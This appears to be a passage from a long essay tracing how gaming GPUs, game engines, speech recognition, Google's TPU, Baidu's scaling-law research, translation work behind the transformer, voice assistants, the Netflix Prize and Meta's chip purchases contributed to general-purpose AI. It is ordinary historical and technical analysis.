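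Cireşan, Meier and colleagues (2010) tested whether backpropagation, the old method of training neural networks, needed anything more than faster computation in *Deep Big Simple Neural Nets Excel on Handwritten Digit Recognition*. The best programs for reading MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, used elaborate techniques. Cireşan and colleagues went back to plain networks and ordinary backpropagation, but made the networks larger and deeper and trained them on slightly distorted copies of the training images. Their best network had 12 million weights and misread 35 of 10,000 test digits (0.35%), compared with 0.39% for the best earlier method.

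Training that network took 114.5 hours on a GTX 280. The card did the main calculations about 40 times as fast as an ordinary processor, which would have needed roughly half a year for the same run. The team beat newer methods with a decades-old algorithm, which is good evidence that computing speed had limited progress, at least on this small problem.

Then came AlexNet, the winner of the 2012 ImageNet contest. Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, trained a network with 60 million weights on 1.2 million labelled photographs. It was too big for the 3 gigabytes of memory on one GeForce GTX 580, so they put half of it on each of two cards and let the halves exchange numbers only at certain layers. Training took five to six days. The contest entry, a variant of this network, had an error rate of 15.3%, against 26.2% for the runner-up.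 (An error here means that the right label was not among a program's five best guesses.)

At one-fiftieth of the speed, a single training run would have taken about nine months, and a network like this takes more than one attempt to get right. Krizhevsky and colleagues wrote that their experiments suggested they could improve the results simply by waiting for faster GPUs and bigger datasets.

Other advances contributed to the result alongside the graphics cards. The team used a simpler kind of unit that, in a test on a smaller network, reached the same training error six times as fast as the traditional kind. That speedup is about 2.6 doublings, nearly half of the 5.6 that a 50-fold faster chip provides. The team also relied on a new technique to stop the network memorising its training images, and on a collection of labelled photographs that hadn't existed a few years earlier.

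The team released their code, cuda-convnet, which *Dive into Deep Learning* describes as the industry standard for several years. Newcomers could already buy the graphics card, and now they could download the software too. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on games and machine learning, suggests that free, high-quality software may have been a separate cause of the deep-learning breakthrough.

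### The hardware lottery

Hooker uses "hardware lottery" to describe a research idea winning because it suits the available chips and software, not because it is better than the alternatives. For example, before settling on neural networks, Steinkraus and colleagues considered putting several other methods on graphics chips, including decision trees and support vector machines. They rejected these methods for fetching too much from memory, even though support vector machines were among the strongest methods of the day for reading digits.

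Some kinds of neural network are also poorly suited to GPUs. Hooker's example is the capsule network, which was designed to better handle rotated objects and the way parts make up a whole. It runs reasonably well on ordinary processors, but its performance drops sharply on GPUs.

Without gaming cards, somebody might have built chips specially for neural networks, as companies and laboratories had already tried to do. Hooker describes parallel machines and neural-network chips from the 1980s and 1990s, some designed for other styles of AI and some promising but short-lived. Thinking Machines, which made the Connection Machine, went bankrupt after its DARPA funding ran out. Each revision of a specialised chip required expensive custom silicon, and there was no consumer market to share the cost. Steinkraus and colleagues, one of whom had witnessed or taken part in several such projects, wrote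 that using dedicated hardware for machine learning "typically ends up in disaster" because the hardware was expensive and unreliable, lacked decent software, and was out of date within a few years.

Ordinary processors could catch up with a specialised chip before it had paid for itself. Suppose the chip would be ten times as fast as today's ordinary processors but takes three years to develop. Dean reports that ordinary processors doubled in performance every 18 months until 2003. At that rate, they would be four times as fast by the time the chip went on sale, and its lead would have shrunk to 2.5-fold. About two years later the lead would be gone. Dean reckons that a machine-learning chip typically needs a life of at least three years to pay for itself, so this one would lose money. Hooker puts the usual cost of developing a next-generation chip at $30 million to $80 million, a large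 sum to recover from two years of sales to laboratories.

Graphics chips avoided this problem because gamers kept paying for new generations. A researcher's program would run faster on the next year's card with little extra work.

### How many years did gamers save?

The usual figure for the advantage of GPUs is 50-fold. It comes from *Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Committee of Deep Neural Nets on GPUs* (2011) and also appears in *Deep Learning in Neural Networks*, the 2014 survey that credited the competitive games market with driving down prices. Jürgen Schmidhuber wrote the survey and was a co-author of Cireşan's in 2010, so the figure is partly one laboratory's account of its own work. But Raina and colleagues at Stanford found an advantage of up to 72-fold, so 50-fold is about right for large networks.

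A fifty-fold gap is about 5.6 doublings. If ordinary processors double in performance per dollar every two years, they need about 11 years to catch up. That time depends heavily on the assumed rate, as the table shows.

| Assumed progress in ordinary computing | Years to become 50 times as fast |
|---|---|
| 1,000-fold per decade (the upper figure in Cireşan and colleagues) | 5.7 |
| 100-fold per decade (their lower figure) | 8.5 |
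| Doubling every 1.5 years (Dean, 1985 to 2003) | 8.5 |
| Doubling every 2 years (Dean, 2003 to 2010) | 11.3 |
| Doubling every 20 years (Dean's expectation for later years) | 113 |

These rates measure slightly different things. Cireşan and colleagues counted computing power per euro, while Dean's figures are for the performance of general-purpose processors regardless of price.

Without the games market, companies would have built specialised chips for neural networks well before the century implied by the last row had passed. Earlier specialised chips failed because ordinary processors soon caught up with them, and a slowdown in ordinary processors removes that problem. If processor performance doubles only every 20 years, a chip with a tenfold lead keeps most of it for its whole commercial life, so any large company with a use for neural networks has good reason to build one. Google built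 such a chip, the TPU, after neural networks improved its speech recognition. Eleven years is therefore best treated as an upper bound.

Rich companies could also do without special chips for a while. Ranzato, Monga and colleagues (2012), in *Building high-level features using large scale unsupervised learning*, trained a network with a billion connections in three days on 1,000 ordinary machines with 16,000 processor cores in total. According to Hooker, another team solved the same task a year later with two processor cores and four GPUs. Without gaming cards, Google would have spent more, while three researchers at the University of Toronto probably could not have built AlexNet.

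Dean writes that Google's training chips have used their special number format since 2015, three years after AlexNet. Google might have built them later if academics hadn't used gaming cards to show what neural networks could do, so a three-year delay is near the low end of the plausible range. The older trend in ordinary processors suggests a delay of about eight and a half years. Three to eight years seems a fair guess, though both ends are quite uncertain. During those years, a few companies that could afford thousands of machines would have done most of the research on large networks.

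That is a large effect for a games market, but a modest part of the overall growth in computing power. Schmidhuber estimates in his survey that GPU-based computers in 2014 were a million times as powerful as desktop machines from the early 1990s. That is about 20 doublings. Graphics chips account for fewer than six of them, and the other 14 or so came from improvements in chipmaking paid for by buyers of all kinds of computers.

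Demand from gamers also explains less of the later progress in graphics chips. Del Sozzo and colleagues date NVIDIA's hardware support for fast 16-bit arithmetic, which suits AI, to 2016 and its tensor cores, circuits that multiply small matrices in a single operation, to 2017. By then AI customers were a reason to add such features. Gaming and AI chips still have enough in common that US export controls have applied to some gaming cards, but much of the progress since 2017 came from the market for AI chips rather than from games.

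### Game engines and recorded play

Games companies have also paid for software that AI researchers use. A game engine is the software that draws a game's scenes and calculates what happens when objects collide. Studios use engines such as Unreal and Unity so they don't have to rewrite this code for each game.

Researchers use game engines as a cheap substitute for the real world. CARLA, an open-source driving simulator from 2017, runs on Unreal. Unity's ML-Agents toolkit lets people train programs inside Unity scenes, and NVIDIA's Isaac simulators for robots use PhysX, a physics engine that began in games. A simulated robot can fall thousands of times without damage while it learns to walk, and developers can test how a simulated car responds to a child running into the road as often as they like.

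Game engine software has spilled over into AI, but so far it has mainly benefited robots and cars. The case that it sped up progress is also weaker than the case for graphics chips. Robotics researchers had their own physics simulators, such as MuJoCo, and could have managed with plainer graphics. Simulated friction and light also differ from the real thing, so a skill learned in a game engine often needs more work before it is useful in the real world.

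Games have also been popular as tests. Dean lists Atari games and StarCraft among the successes of reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards by trial and error. Developers now use reinforcement learning to refine general-purpose models. It is hard to credit competition between games companies for this, because although they made the games, research laboratories chose them as benchmarks and paid for the programs that learned to play them.

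Recorded gameplay is a newer resource for training AI. In 2022 OpenAI paid contractors to play Minecraft while it logged their key presses and mouse movements. It trained a model on those recordings to predict the key presses behind gameplay videos, then used that model to label about 70,000 hours of video from the internet. A second model learned to play by imitating the actions in the labeled videos. Google DeepMind's Genie, from 2024, learned from videos of platform games to generate simple worlds that respond to a player's actions. Researchers call such systems world models because they predict how a scene will change when someone acts in it.

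World models seem to have contributed little to general-purpose AI by 2026, though they may matter a lot for robots, which need to predict the consequences of their actions. The leading general models learned most of what they can do from text, code and images, and there is no public evidence that gameplay footage gave any of them a broad new ability. This judgement might need to change if a general-purpose robot arrives.

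### What AI has done to gaming

Much AI technology now flows back into games. Peddie describes how tensor cores, which NVIDIA first used to speed up AI training, now fill in missing pixels, generate extra frames and clean up images in games. In the same March 2026 speech, Huang presented the fifth version of DLSS, NVIDIA's system for this, as a blend of conventional 3D graphics and generative AI. heise online's *Jensen Huang*, a German news report on the speech, notes that critics called the demonstration scenes AI slop because the characters had taken on an AI look.

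Gaming used to be NVIDIA's core business. In the quarter before the speech, GeForce cards brought in $3.7 billion, while AI chips and servers brought in more than $62 billion, according to heise online. It also found that most cards in the latest GeForce series were only moderately faster than their predecessors, and that AI-generated frames were one of the main differences. Huang called GeForce the company's "greatest marketing campaign", reasoning that children whose parents buy them gaming cards grow up to be developers.

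Gamers and AI companies also need memory from the same handful of manufacturers. Del Sozzo and colleagues note that NVIDIA's data-centre GPUs began using high-bandwidth memory, which is made of stacked memory chips, in 2016, while desktop cards still use a cheaper type. When manufacturers switch production lines to memory for AI, they can make less for gaming cards, which tends to make those cards scarcer or more expensive. AI hardware brings NVIDIA about 17 times as much revenue as GeForce, so gamers are poorly placed to outbid data centres for memory.

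## Voice search, speech assistants and translation

Speech recognition was one of the first products that large companies rebuilt around neural networks. Google designed its own AI chips as a result, and several researchers at the Chinese search company Baidu learned from the work how steadily networks improve with more data. Siri and Alexa, the best-known speech products, contributed much less to general-purpose AI, despite years of rivalry and very large budgets.

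### How neural networks took over speech recognition

The Gaussian mixture model was the speech recognition industry's standard tool for about 30 years, according to Sak, Senior and colleagues' *Google voice search* (2015). A speech recogniser cut a recording into frames of a few hundredths of a second. The mixture model described each speech sound as a blend of bell curves and scored how well each frame fitted each sound. A hidden Markov model then found the sequence of sounds that best explained the scores. A neural network can do the scoring instead, by taking in several neighbouring frames at once and giving a probability for each sound.

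Researchers had tried this by the early 1990s, but mixture models remained the standard. In 2009 Abdel-rahman Mohamed, George Dahl and Geoffrey Hinton at the University of Toronto got better results with deeper networks on TIMIT, a small public collection of recorded sentences. Dahl then worked with Microsoft researchers on Bing Voice Search, a product the company considered business-critical. Microsoft's *DNN Research Improves Bing Voice Search* reports that they cut errors by 16%, a result they presented in May 2011. Later that year Frank Seide, Gang Li and Dong Yu of Microsoft cut the word error rate on recorded telephone conversations from 27.4% to 18.5%, a reduction of about a third. (The word error rate counts wrong, missing and extra words as a share of the words spoken.)

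In Google's first large test, which also involved a Toronto researcher, Jaitly, Nguyen and colleagues trained a network on 5,870 hours of voice searches, and it beat Google's best mixture model. Google put neural networks into its speech recognition with the Jelly Bean version of Android (Vanhoucke, *Speech Recognition and Deep Learning*, 2012). VentureBeat (2017) reported that the company's word error rate had fallen by more than 30% by January 2017. Jeff Dean of Google credited neural networks, though five more years of recordings must have helped too.

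In 2012 Hinton, Deng and colleagues reported in *Deep Neural Networks for Acoustic Modeling in Speech Recognition* that four research groups, at Toronto, Microsoft, Google and IBM, had all found that deep networks beat mixture models, sometimes by a wide margin.

The University of Toronto supplied the method and several of the researchers. The companies supplied computers, a live service to test it on and thousands of hours of spoken phone requests, which no university had. Their products therefore helped scale the method up and prove its value, but did not lead to its invention. Rivalry probably sped up adoption. Apple launched Siri in October 2011, and Google released a competitor, Google Now, with Android Jelly Bean the following summer.

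### The chip Google built for voice search

Neural networks that recognise speech do a lot of arithmetic each time someone speaks. Google's engineers had discussed special chips since 2006, but the few programs that could use them already ran almost free on spare capacity in the company's data centres, so the chips would have saved little. Jouppi, Young and colleagues (2017) give this account in *In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit*.

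Google changed its mind and paid for its own chip, the Tensor Processing Unit, because of a 2013 projection about a narrow product, voice search. If people used voice search for three minutes a day, and neural networks recognised the speech on ordinary processors, Google would have to double its data centres. *In-Data Center Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit* (2017), the team's conference slides, gives a higher figure, two to three times the whole fleet, and calls the scenario a "success-disaster". Data Center Dynamics notes that people never quite used voice search that much.

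Google aimed for ten times the performance per dollar of a graphics chip. Its team started in 2014 and had the Tensor Processing Unit, or TPU, running in data centres 15 months later. According to *An in-depth look at Google's first Tensor Processing Unit (TPU)* (Sato and Young, 2017), such chips usually take several years, and the project's leader was still hiring designers during the work. To save time, the team put the TPU on a card that fitted into a server's hard-disk slot.

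The main part of the TPU is a grid of 256 × 256 arithmetic units. The chip loads a block of the network's weights into the grid and feeds the inputs in from the left. Each unit multiplies an input by its weight, adds the result to a running sum and passes the numbers to its neighbours, so the chip rarely needs to access memory mid-calculation. Each of the 65,536 units can do one multiplication and one addition 700 million times a second, for a total of about 92 trillion operations a second.

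The units fit on a small chip because they work with 8-bit whole numbers. These are usually precise enough to run a trained network, and multiplying them takes about a sixth as much energy and chip area as multiplying 16-bit floating-point numbers.

Jouppi and colleagues tested the TPU on six networks that represented 95% of the demand for neural networks in Google's data centres. Weighted by use, it was about 15 times as fast as an NVIDIA K80 graphics chip and 29 times as fast as an Intel server processor. Part of the gap came from the need to answer users quickly. For one network, Google wanted 99% of answers within 7 milliseconds. Under that limit, the K80 reached only 37% of its top speed, while the TPU reached 80%.

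Google partly foresaw how it would reuse the TPU. Jouppi and colleagues write that neural networks suit many problems, so a chip designed for them could serve "speech, vision, language, translation, search ranking, and many more". By July 2016, simple layered networks, including the search-ranking system RankBrain, accounted for 61% of TPU use. Recurrent networks, including one for Google Translate, accounted for 29%. *Quantifying the performance of the TPU, our first machine learning chip* (Jouppi, 2017) reports that TPUs also helped Google DeepMind's AlphaGo program beat the Go champion Lee Sedol.

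All of this reuse happened within one company. In Bresnahan's model, k was high because the company that needed a chip for speech also owned the translation and search products that could share it. But the engineers listed separate narrow tasks as uses for the chip, and their published reasons for building it do not mention an AI model that could do all of them.

Google bought graphics chips for training because the first TPU's 8-bit numbers would have caused a worse version of the rounding problem on ATI's 24-bit graphics card. The second TPU, announced in May 2017, multiplied numbers in the bfloat16 format, which covers the same range as a 32-bit number with fewer digits of precision. It also had faster memory and direct links between chips, so a single training job could run on 256 of them.

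In 2022 Google used 6,144 fourth-generation TPUs to train PaLM, a language model with 540 billion weights. Google now trains and runs its Gemini models on TPUs and rents the chips to other developers. Anthropic announced in October 2025 that it would use up to a million of them.

Without the voice-search projection, Google would probably have built a chip like the TPU a year or two later, because search ranking and translation soon needed a lot of computing power too. The delay to general-purpose AI would probably have been shorter, since developers could train large models on other hardware, as OpenAI did when it trained GPT-3 on NVIDIA's graphics chips. TPUs have mattered more for increasing the total supply of AI chips and giving developers an alternative to NVIDIA.

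### Baidu finds a regular pattern

Baidu gave the researcher Andrew Ng a $100 million budget to research and deploy AI, according to Big Technology (2025). Its Silicon Valley laboratory worked on technologies that would affect at least 100 million people, according to Y Combinator (2017). One of the laboratory's first projects was speech recognition for Baidu's search engine.

In *Deep Speech 2*, Amodei, Anubhai and colleagues (2015) replaced most of the usual chain of components with one network that turned sound into letters or Chinese characters. They trained the English version on 11,940 hours of speech, including 8,600 from Baidu's own collections. It made fewer errors than paid human transcribers on three of four tests with people reading aloud, but did worse on most accents and in real background noise.

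The team also trained the same network on random samples of the data. Its word error rate was 29.2% with 120 hours of speech, 13.8% with 1,200 hours and 8.5% with 12,000 hours. Amodei and colleagues summarise this as a fall of about 40% for every tenfold increase in data, though the first tenfold increase cut errors by 53% and the second by 39%.

A training run would have taken three to six weeks on one graphics chip, so Baidu's speech team used 8 or 16. After every step, the chips had to combine their corrections to the weights. The team wrote its own version of ring all-reduce, a supercomputing method in which each chip passes partial sums to the next, and it made training 2.5 times as fast. This work on a speech product led to a modest spillover of software. Baidu released code for the method in 2017, and Uber built Horovod, a widely used tool for training networks on many chips, around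 the same idea.

Baidu's best-known contribution came from checking whether the pattern in speech held elsewhere. Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, used about 50 years' worth of graphics-chip time to train networks for speech, translation, word prediction and image recognition on progressively larger samples. In each case the error followed a power law:

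error = α × m^β

Here m is the amount of training data, α depends on the task and the network, and β is a negative number that sets how fast the error falls. For speech β was −0.299, so ten times the data multiplies the error by 10^−0.299, or about 0.5. A recogniser with a 10% error rate after 1,000 hours of speech would reach about 5% after 10,000 hours and 2.5% after 100,000. The pattern can't continue forever, because some recordings are unintelligible and some labels are wrong.

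The table applies the formula to the values of β that Hestness and colleagues measured.

| Task | β | Fall in error with ten times the data | Data needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image recognition | −0.309 | 51% | 9 times as much |
| Speech recognition | −0.299 | 50% | 10 times as much |
| Translation | −0.128 | 26% | 225 times as much |
| Word prediction | −0.066 | 14% | nearly 40,000 times as much |

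The error measures differ between tasks, so the rows are only roughly comparable. Better network designs lowered α but left β almost unchanged. For example, two quite different kinds of language network improved at nearly the same rate. A company could therefore estimate the improvement from more data before paying for the data.

Judging by the table, word prediction was the task least likely to improve quickly, and Hestness and colleagues concluded that language models would need far more data to improve much. Language models later became the main route to general-purpose AI, partly because so much text was available and nobody had to label it.

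### Did speech recognition lead to large language models?

Researchers knew of power laws in machine learning before Baidu studied them. *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (2021) traces the general idea to at least the 1980s but credits Hestness and colleagues at Baidu with bringing it to a contemporary audience. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) likewise places their study at the start of modern work on the subject.

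OpenAI published *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) shortly before GPT-3. The paper describes the Baidu study as one of two that were "perhaps the closest to ours" but reaches a different conclusion about how to use extra computing power. Baidu had found that the amount of data should grow faster than the size of the model. OpenAI found the reverse and accordingly made GPT-3 very large for the amount of text it was trained on.

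The stronger link is through Dario Amodei, who joined Baidu in November 2014, later led the GPT-3 project at OpenAI and then co-founded Anthropic. In a 2023 Dwarkesh Podcast interview, *Dario Amodei (Anthropic CEO)*, he said he was lucky that Baidu had just told his team to build the best speech recogniser it could and had given it plenty of data and graphics chips. A young academic, he said, has to come up with an idea that seems clever and new. Amodei tried adding layers and data and training for longer, and saw "very consistent patterns".

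In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Dario Amodei*, Amodei said he at first thought the pattern might be limited to speech, and that he did not measure it precisely at the time. Between 2014 and 2017, he became convinced that it extended beyond speech. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, told him that models "just want to learn", and he saw the same pattern in robotics and in programs that played the video game Dota. The results from GPT-1, OpenAI's first large language model, persuaded him that language was the area to scale up.

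Greg Diamos, who worked with Amodei at Baidu and co-wrote the 2017 study, gives speech a larger role. In Nutanix's *Creating AI to Give People Superpowers* (2024), Diamos recalls that a colleague, Jesse Engel, tried many settings of the speech system and plotted accuracy against data and model size. The team then spent about a year looking for other tasks where the relationship did not hold. They tested language models because speech recognisers used them as a kind of spell-checker. Diamos says that Amodei took the finding and "went on to put it into GPT-2".

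That must mean what Amodei had seen in the laboratory rather than the published study, since he had moved to OpenAI by 2016 and the study came out in December 2017. Amodei has also placed the decisive moment later. At the Council on Foreign Relations he described his group at OpenAI in 2019 and 2020 as among the first to recognise scaling laws, and he told the venture-capital firm a16z that GPT-2 gave him confidence. The accounts are consistent if he formed a hunch at Baidu and found the evidence for it at OpenAI. Both men benefit from having been early, so they may remember their own roles a little too favourably.

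Ng, who led the laboratory, did not expect this outcome. He told Fortune (2015) that learning to match inputs to labels, the method behind the speech system, was "such a narrow form of learning" and that talk of superintelligence was overblown.

Baidu's work on speech recognition shaped the scaling of language models, mostly through one person. Without it, that scaling would probably have come months rather than years later, because Sutskever and a few others had independently reached similar views.

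### A translation model becomes the standard design

The transformer came from work on translation. Google researchers introduced it in June 2017 in *Attention Is All You Need*. The recurrent networks that Google Translate then used read a sentence one word at a time, so the calculation for the fiftieth word had to wait for the first 49. They also made poor use of chips that are best at multiplying large matrices. In Jouppi and colleagues' tests, one recurrent network ran no faster on a TPU than on a graphics chip, while two convolutional networks, for image recognition and Go, ran about 25 times as fast on the TPU.

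A transformer compares all the words in a sentence at once, in a step called attention. For each word, the network computes three lists of numbers: a query, a key and a value. It multiplies the word's query by every word's key to get a score for each pair, then turns the scores into percentages that add up to 100. The word's new representation is the average of all the values, weighted by those percentages. In a sentence about a boat tied up at a bank, the network can give "boat" a large weight when it computes the new representation of "bank", which helps it choose the right translation. A 50-word sentence has 2,500 pairs, and a chip can score them all in a single matrix multiplication.

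"Attention Is All You Need" tested the Transformer design on data from a public translation contest. The design scored 28.4 in English-to-German translation on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations, about two points above the best earlier systems. The largest version took three and a half days to train on eight NVIDIA graphics chips.

Product rivalry played some part in this. Google's translation service had competitors and had switched to neural networks only the year before. Jakob Uszkoreit, who proposed relying on attention alone, had joined a team in 2012 that was trying to answer questions directly on Google's search page. He later recalled that managers took much more interest in the team after Apple announced Siri because they feared losing search traffic, a reaction he called a false panic.

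Open research played at least as large a part. Researchers at the University of Montreal introduced attention for translation in 2014. The contest's organisers were mostly academics, and many of its training sentences came from the proceedings of the European Parliament. Google also let its researchers publish the full design, which it would have had little reason to do if it cared only about beating other translation services.

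Google's publication of the transformer mattered because the company made little use of its wider potential at first. Big Technology writes that Google "mostly sat on it" while OpenAI developed GPT-1, which it released in 2018. OpenAI was then a non-profit laboratory with no translation service or other product to improve.

A month before Google published the transformer, a team at Facebook published a translation network that also processed words in parallel, using the kind of layers common in image recognition. If Google had never worked on translation, somebody else would probably have found a design that trained as efficiently within a year or two, though perhaps a different one.

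### Why Siri and Alexa stayed narrow

Apple bought Siri in 2010, after DARPA had funded much of the research behind it. Amazon launched Alexa in 2014, and by 2019 it had about 10,000 people working on Alexa and its devices. The division that makes Alexa's speakers reportedly lost more than $25 billion between 2017 and 2021. These assistants did not produce general-purpose AI, which suggests that spending and competition are not enough to produce it.

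Speech assistants used neural networks to recognize speech, and their recognition improved a great deal. But to act on the words, they relied on developers to define an "intent" for each kind of request and the details it needed. "Set a timer for ten minutes" matched a timer intent with a duration of ten minutes, and the assistant passed both to a program that somebody had written to run timers. A request such as "Is it warm enough to eat outside?" worked only if a developer had expected people to ask about the weather that way.

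Adding intents made the assistants more useful but not much more general. Amazon let outside companies add "skills", and by 2019 Alexa had more than 100,000, but each was a separate program with its own intents, so a skill for ordering pizza did not help the assistant book a train. Each addition also made it harder to tell similar requests apart. John Burkey, a former Apple engineer, said in 2023 that adding a few new phrases to Siri could mean rebuilding its whole database, which took up to six weeks. These systems were the kind of tailored technology that Bresnahan warned might not be usable for anything else.

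The way companies judged the assistants also discouraged a change of approach. Most people used them for music, timers and the weather, so teams worked on answering those requests quickly and correctly. A language model from 2019 would have scored worse on almost everything the teams measured, because it was slower, more expensive and sometimes made things up. Mihail Eric, who had worked on Alexa's research, later also blamed tight restrictions on the use of customer data and separate teams repeating one another's work.

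Building Alexa left Amazon with people who knew AI. In 2023 Rohit Prasad, Alexa's chief scientist, took charge of the group that built Amazon's Nova models. OpenAI had already released ChatGPT by then, so the Alexa staff's experience helped Amazon catch up but did little to make general-purpose AI arrive sooner.

General-purpose models have benefited voice assistants more than the reverse. In February 2025 Amazon announced Alexa+, a rebuilt assistant that uses general models, including Amazon's Nova and Anthropic's Claude, to interpret a request and choose which services to call. Apple tried to combine a language model with the old Siri, found the result too unreliable to release, and began again with a new design. In January 2026 Apple and Google announced that the next generation of Apple's models, including those behind the new Siri, would be based on Gemini.

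## Recommendation feeds and trading firms: computing capacity put to a second use

Siri and Alexa produced little that a general-purpose model could use. The software that runs video feeds and trading funds is just as narrow, but some of the companies using it also owned thousands of processors that they could switch to language models. Meta was buying chips to catch up with TikTok before it released its Llama models, and the Chinese trading fund High-Flyer had about 10,000 GPUs before it founded DeepSeek.

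### How a feed picks the next video

A short-video feed has a fraction of a second to choose from hundreds of millions of videos. It usually does this in two stages. Retrieval narrows the pool to a few hundred or a few thousand candidates, using a calculation that takes little computing power. Ranking then runs a larger neural network on each candidate to estimate how likely the user is to watch, like or share it, and the feed shows the highest-scoring videos.

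A video's ID number is an arbitrary label, so a network can't do useful arithmetic on it. *Deep Learning Recommendation Model for Personalization and Recommendation Systems* (Naumov, Mudigere and colleagues, 2019) describes how Facebook, now Meta, dealt with this. An embedding table holds one row of numbers for every ID, and training adjusts those numbers like any other weights. To compare two rows, the model multiplies them number by number and adds up the results. Suppose a user's row is (0.9, 0.1), a cooking video's is (0.8, 0.2) and a football video's is (0.1, 0.9). The user scores 0.74 with the cooking video and 0.18 with the football video. Real rows are much longer, and nobody decides in advance what each number means.

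Facebook's model has a separate table for each kind of ID and takes one row from each. A small network turns ordinary quantities, such as a video's age, into one more row of the same length, and the model compares every pair of rows. One public advertising dataset has 26 kinds of ID, which makes 27 rows and 351 pairs. A second network turns the results into the probability of a click.

These tables can be very large. One covering 100 million videos, with 128 four-byte numbers per video, would take up 51 gigabytes, but scoring a single video reads only 512 bytes of it. A recommender therefore leaves nearly all its weights untouched each time and does hardly any arithmetic on the few it looks up, whereas a standard language model uses all its weights for every token.

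*Two-dimensional Sparse Parallelism for Large Scale Deep Learning Recommendation Model Training* (2025) mentions an advertising recommender with up to 3.2 trillion weights, over 98% of them in embedding tables. That leaves fewer than 64 billion for the networks that do most of the calculating. At four bytes each, the weights alone would fill the memory of 160 GPUs with 80 gigabytes apiece. Baidu's embedding tables for advertising reached 10 terabytes, according to *Embedding Compression in Recommender Systems* (2024), while the neural networks attached to such tables are usually fairly shallow.

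The lookups are also scattered. One user's history may point to rows at opposite ends of a table, and the next user's to different rows. *DeepRecSys* (2020) describes this memory access as sparse and irregular, which makes it hard for a processor to fetch the right data in advance. Naumov and colleagues therefore describe Facebook's model as limited by the size and speed of memory.

| | Feed recommender | Language model |
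|---|---|---|
| Where most weights are | Tables, with a few rows read per prediction | Matrices, with all or many weights used per token |
| Main bottleneck in training | Memory | Arithmetic |
| Typical training jobs at Meta | Many, on fewer GPUs each | Few, on thousands of GPUs each |
| Main training data | Clicks and viewing records | Text, code and images |

A company that runs a recommendation feed can reuse its GPUs, buildings, power supplies and experienced staff to develop a language model. It can't reuse the feed's embedding tables, since a row of numbers representing a particular cooking video doesn't help a model write a contract. Viewing records are also little use for teaching a model to write.

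Some of the networking know-how may transfer more easily. No single chip could hold Facebook's tables, so Naumov and colleagues spread them over several chips and gave each chip its own copy of the smaller networks. Each chip looks up rows for all the users being processed, then sends every other chip the rows that chip needs. Standard software didn't support splitting the tables while copying the networks, so Facebook wrote its own. Many recent language models are mixtures of experts, in which each token uses only some parts of the network, so they send tokens between chips in a similar all-to-all exchange. An engineer who had made the first exchange fast would have had a head start on the second, though the resemblance doesn't prove that one came from the other.

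### The Netflix Prize

In 2006 Netflix, which then rented out DVDs by post, offered $1 million to the first team to predict customers' film ratings 10% more accurately than its own recommender, Cinematch. It released about 100 million ratings by 480,000 customers for the teams to train on. Accuracy was measured by root mean squared error, which is the square root of the average squared gap between predicted and actual ratings. Predicting each film's average rating for every customer gave an error of about 1.05 stars, and Cinematch's error was about 0.95.

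The winning team reached 0.8567 in 2009, an improvement of 10.06%. Another team matched its score but submitted some 20 minutes later.

Netflix never used the full winning system. Xavier Amatriain, who worked on the company's recommendations, explains in *Big & Personal* that the system blended hundreds of models and that the extra accuracy did not seem worth the engineering effort. Netflix had also begun streaming films by then, so it could see what people watched instead of relying on their star ratings.

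Netflix got more from an entry that won an interim prize in 2007 with an 8.43% improvement. That entry combined 107 algorithms and took its team more than 2,000 hours. Netflix picked out the best two, which together had an error of 0.88 and delivered roughly nine-tenths of the improvement. It adapted them to handle 5 billion ratings and put them into service. *The Netflix Recommender System* (Gomez-Uribe and Hunt, 2015) reports that algorithms from the contest were still predicting ratings at Netflix, although the company had found better ways to choose what to show. Fortune (2009) reported that Reed Hastings, the chief executive, thought the prize had more than paid for itself.

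The contest had much less effect outside recommendation. One of the two algorithms, matrix factorisation, gives each customer and each film a row of numbers and compares the rows, and Naumov and colleagues present it as a forerunner of their embedding tables. The other was a kind of neural network invented in the 1980s that today's language models don't use. The accuracy target also limited the contest's wider effect. People rate films inconsistently, and Amatriain notes that the prize threshold was close to the best accuracy that such ratings allow. Teams spent much of their time blending models to gain the last few hundredths of a star, which taught them little about building a more general system.

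### Meta doubles an order

Facebook and Instagram used to show users mostly posts from people and pages they already followed. TikTok recommended videos from anyone, and Meta had to do the same with Reels, its own short videos. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, described the change in an April 2024 podcast interview with Dwarkesh Patel (*Mark Zuckerberg*). The pool of posts Meta might show a user grew from thousands to hundreds of millions. Meta needed more GPUs to train the larger recommenders, and a shortage of them slowed its attempt to catch up with TikTok.

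Zuckerberg said he resolved never to be in that situation again. He decided to order enough GPUs for Reels and the other feeds, and then to double the order, in case of "something on the horizon that we can't see yet". When Patel asked whether he knew it would be AI, Zuckerberg replied that he had expected it to involve training large models, but probably for recommending content.

On this account, rivalry with TikTok directly explains the first half of the chip order and partly explains the second. Meta had learned from Reels how damaging a shortage could be, but it bought the extra chips as a deliberate hedge, and the Reels budget alone would not have justified them. In Bresnahan's model, Zuckerberg's chance of foreseeing the second use was well above zero, even though he guessed wrong about what it would be. An official reading Meta's plans in 2022 would have found a great deal of spare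 capacity with no particular purpose.

Zuckerberg told this story on the day Meta released Llama 3, when the purchase looked wise. Some evidence from closer to the time supports it. *Meta's Bizarre AI Infrastructure Choice Costs Them $100s of Millions* (Dylan Patel and Wong, 2023) quotes Meta's February 2023 earnings call, in which the company said it had shifted its models from CPUs towards GPUs and had begun a surge of spending on AI infrastructure the year before. ChatGPT came out on 30 November 2022, so most of that first year's spending preceded the rush into language models. The quoted remarks don't mention a doubled order, and the main evidence for it is Zuckerberg's word. But he attributed the decision to having fallen behind, which he would be unlikely to invent if he wanted to look farsighted.

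### Which chips trained Llama

In the interview, Patel mentioned that Meta would have 350,000 GPUs by the end of 2024. Zuckerberg answered that this was "the whole fleet", much of which trained and ran the recommenders for Reels, Facebook and Instagram. Meta had built two separate clusters for its largest models, each with 24,576 NVIDIA H100s (Meta, 2024). Together they made up about 14% of the 350,000 H100s Meta planned to have. Converge Digest reported that by 2025 the fleet was equivalent to more than 600,000 H100s and still served both recommenders and Llama.

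Reels contributed less to the first two Llama models. Meta says a separate research cluster of 16,000 older A100 chips, which it announced in 2022, played an important role in their development.

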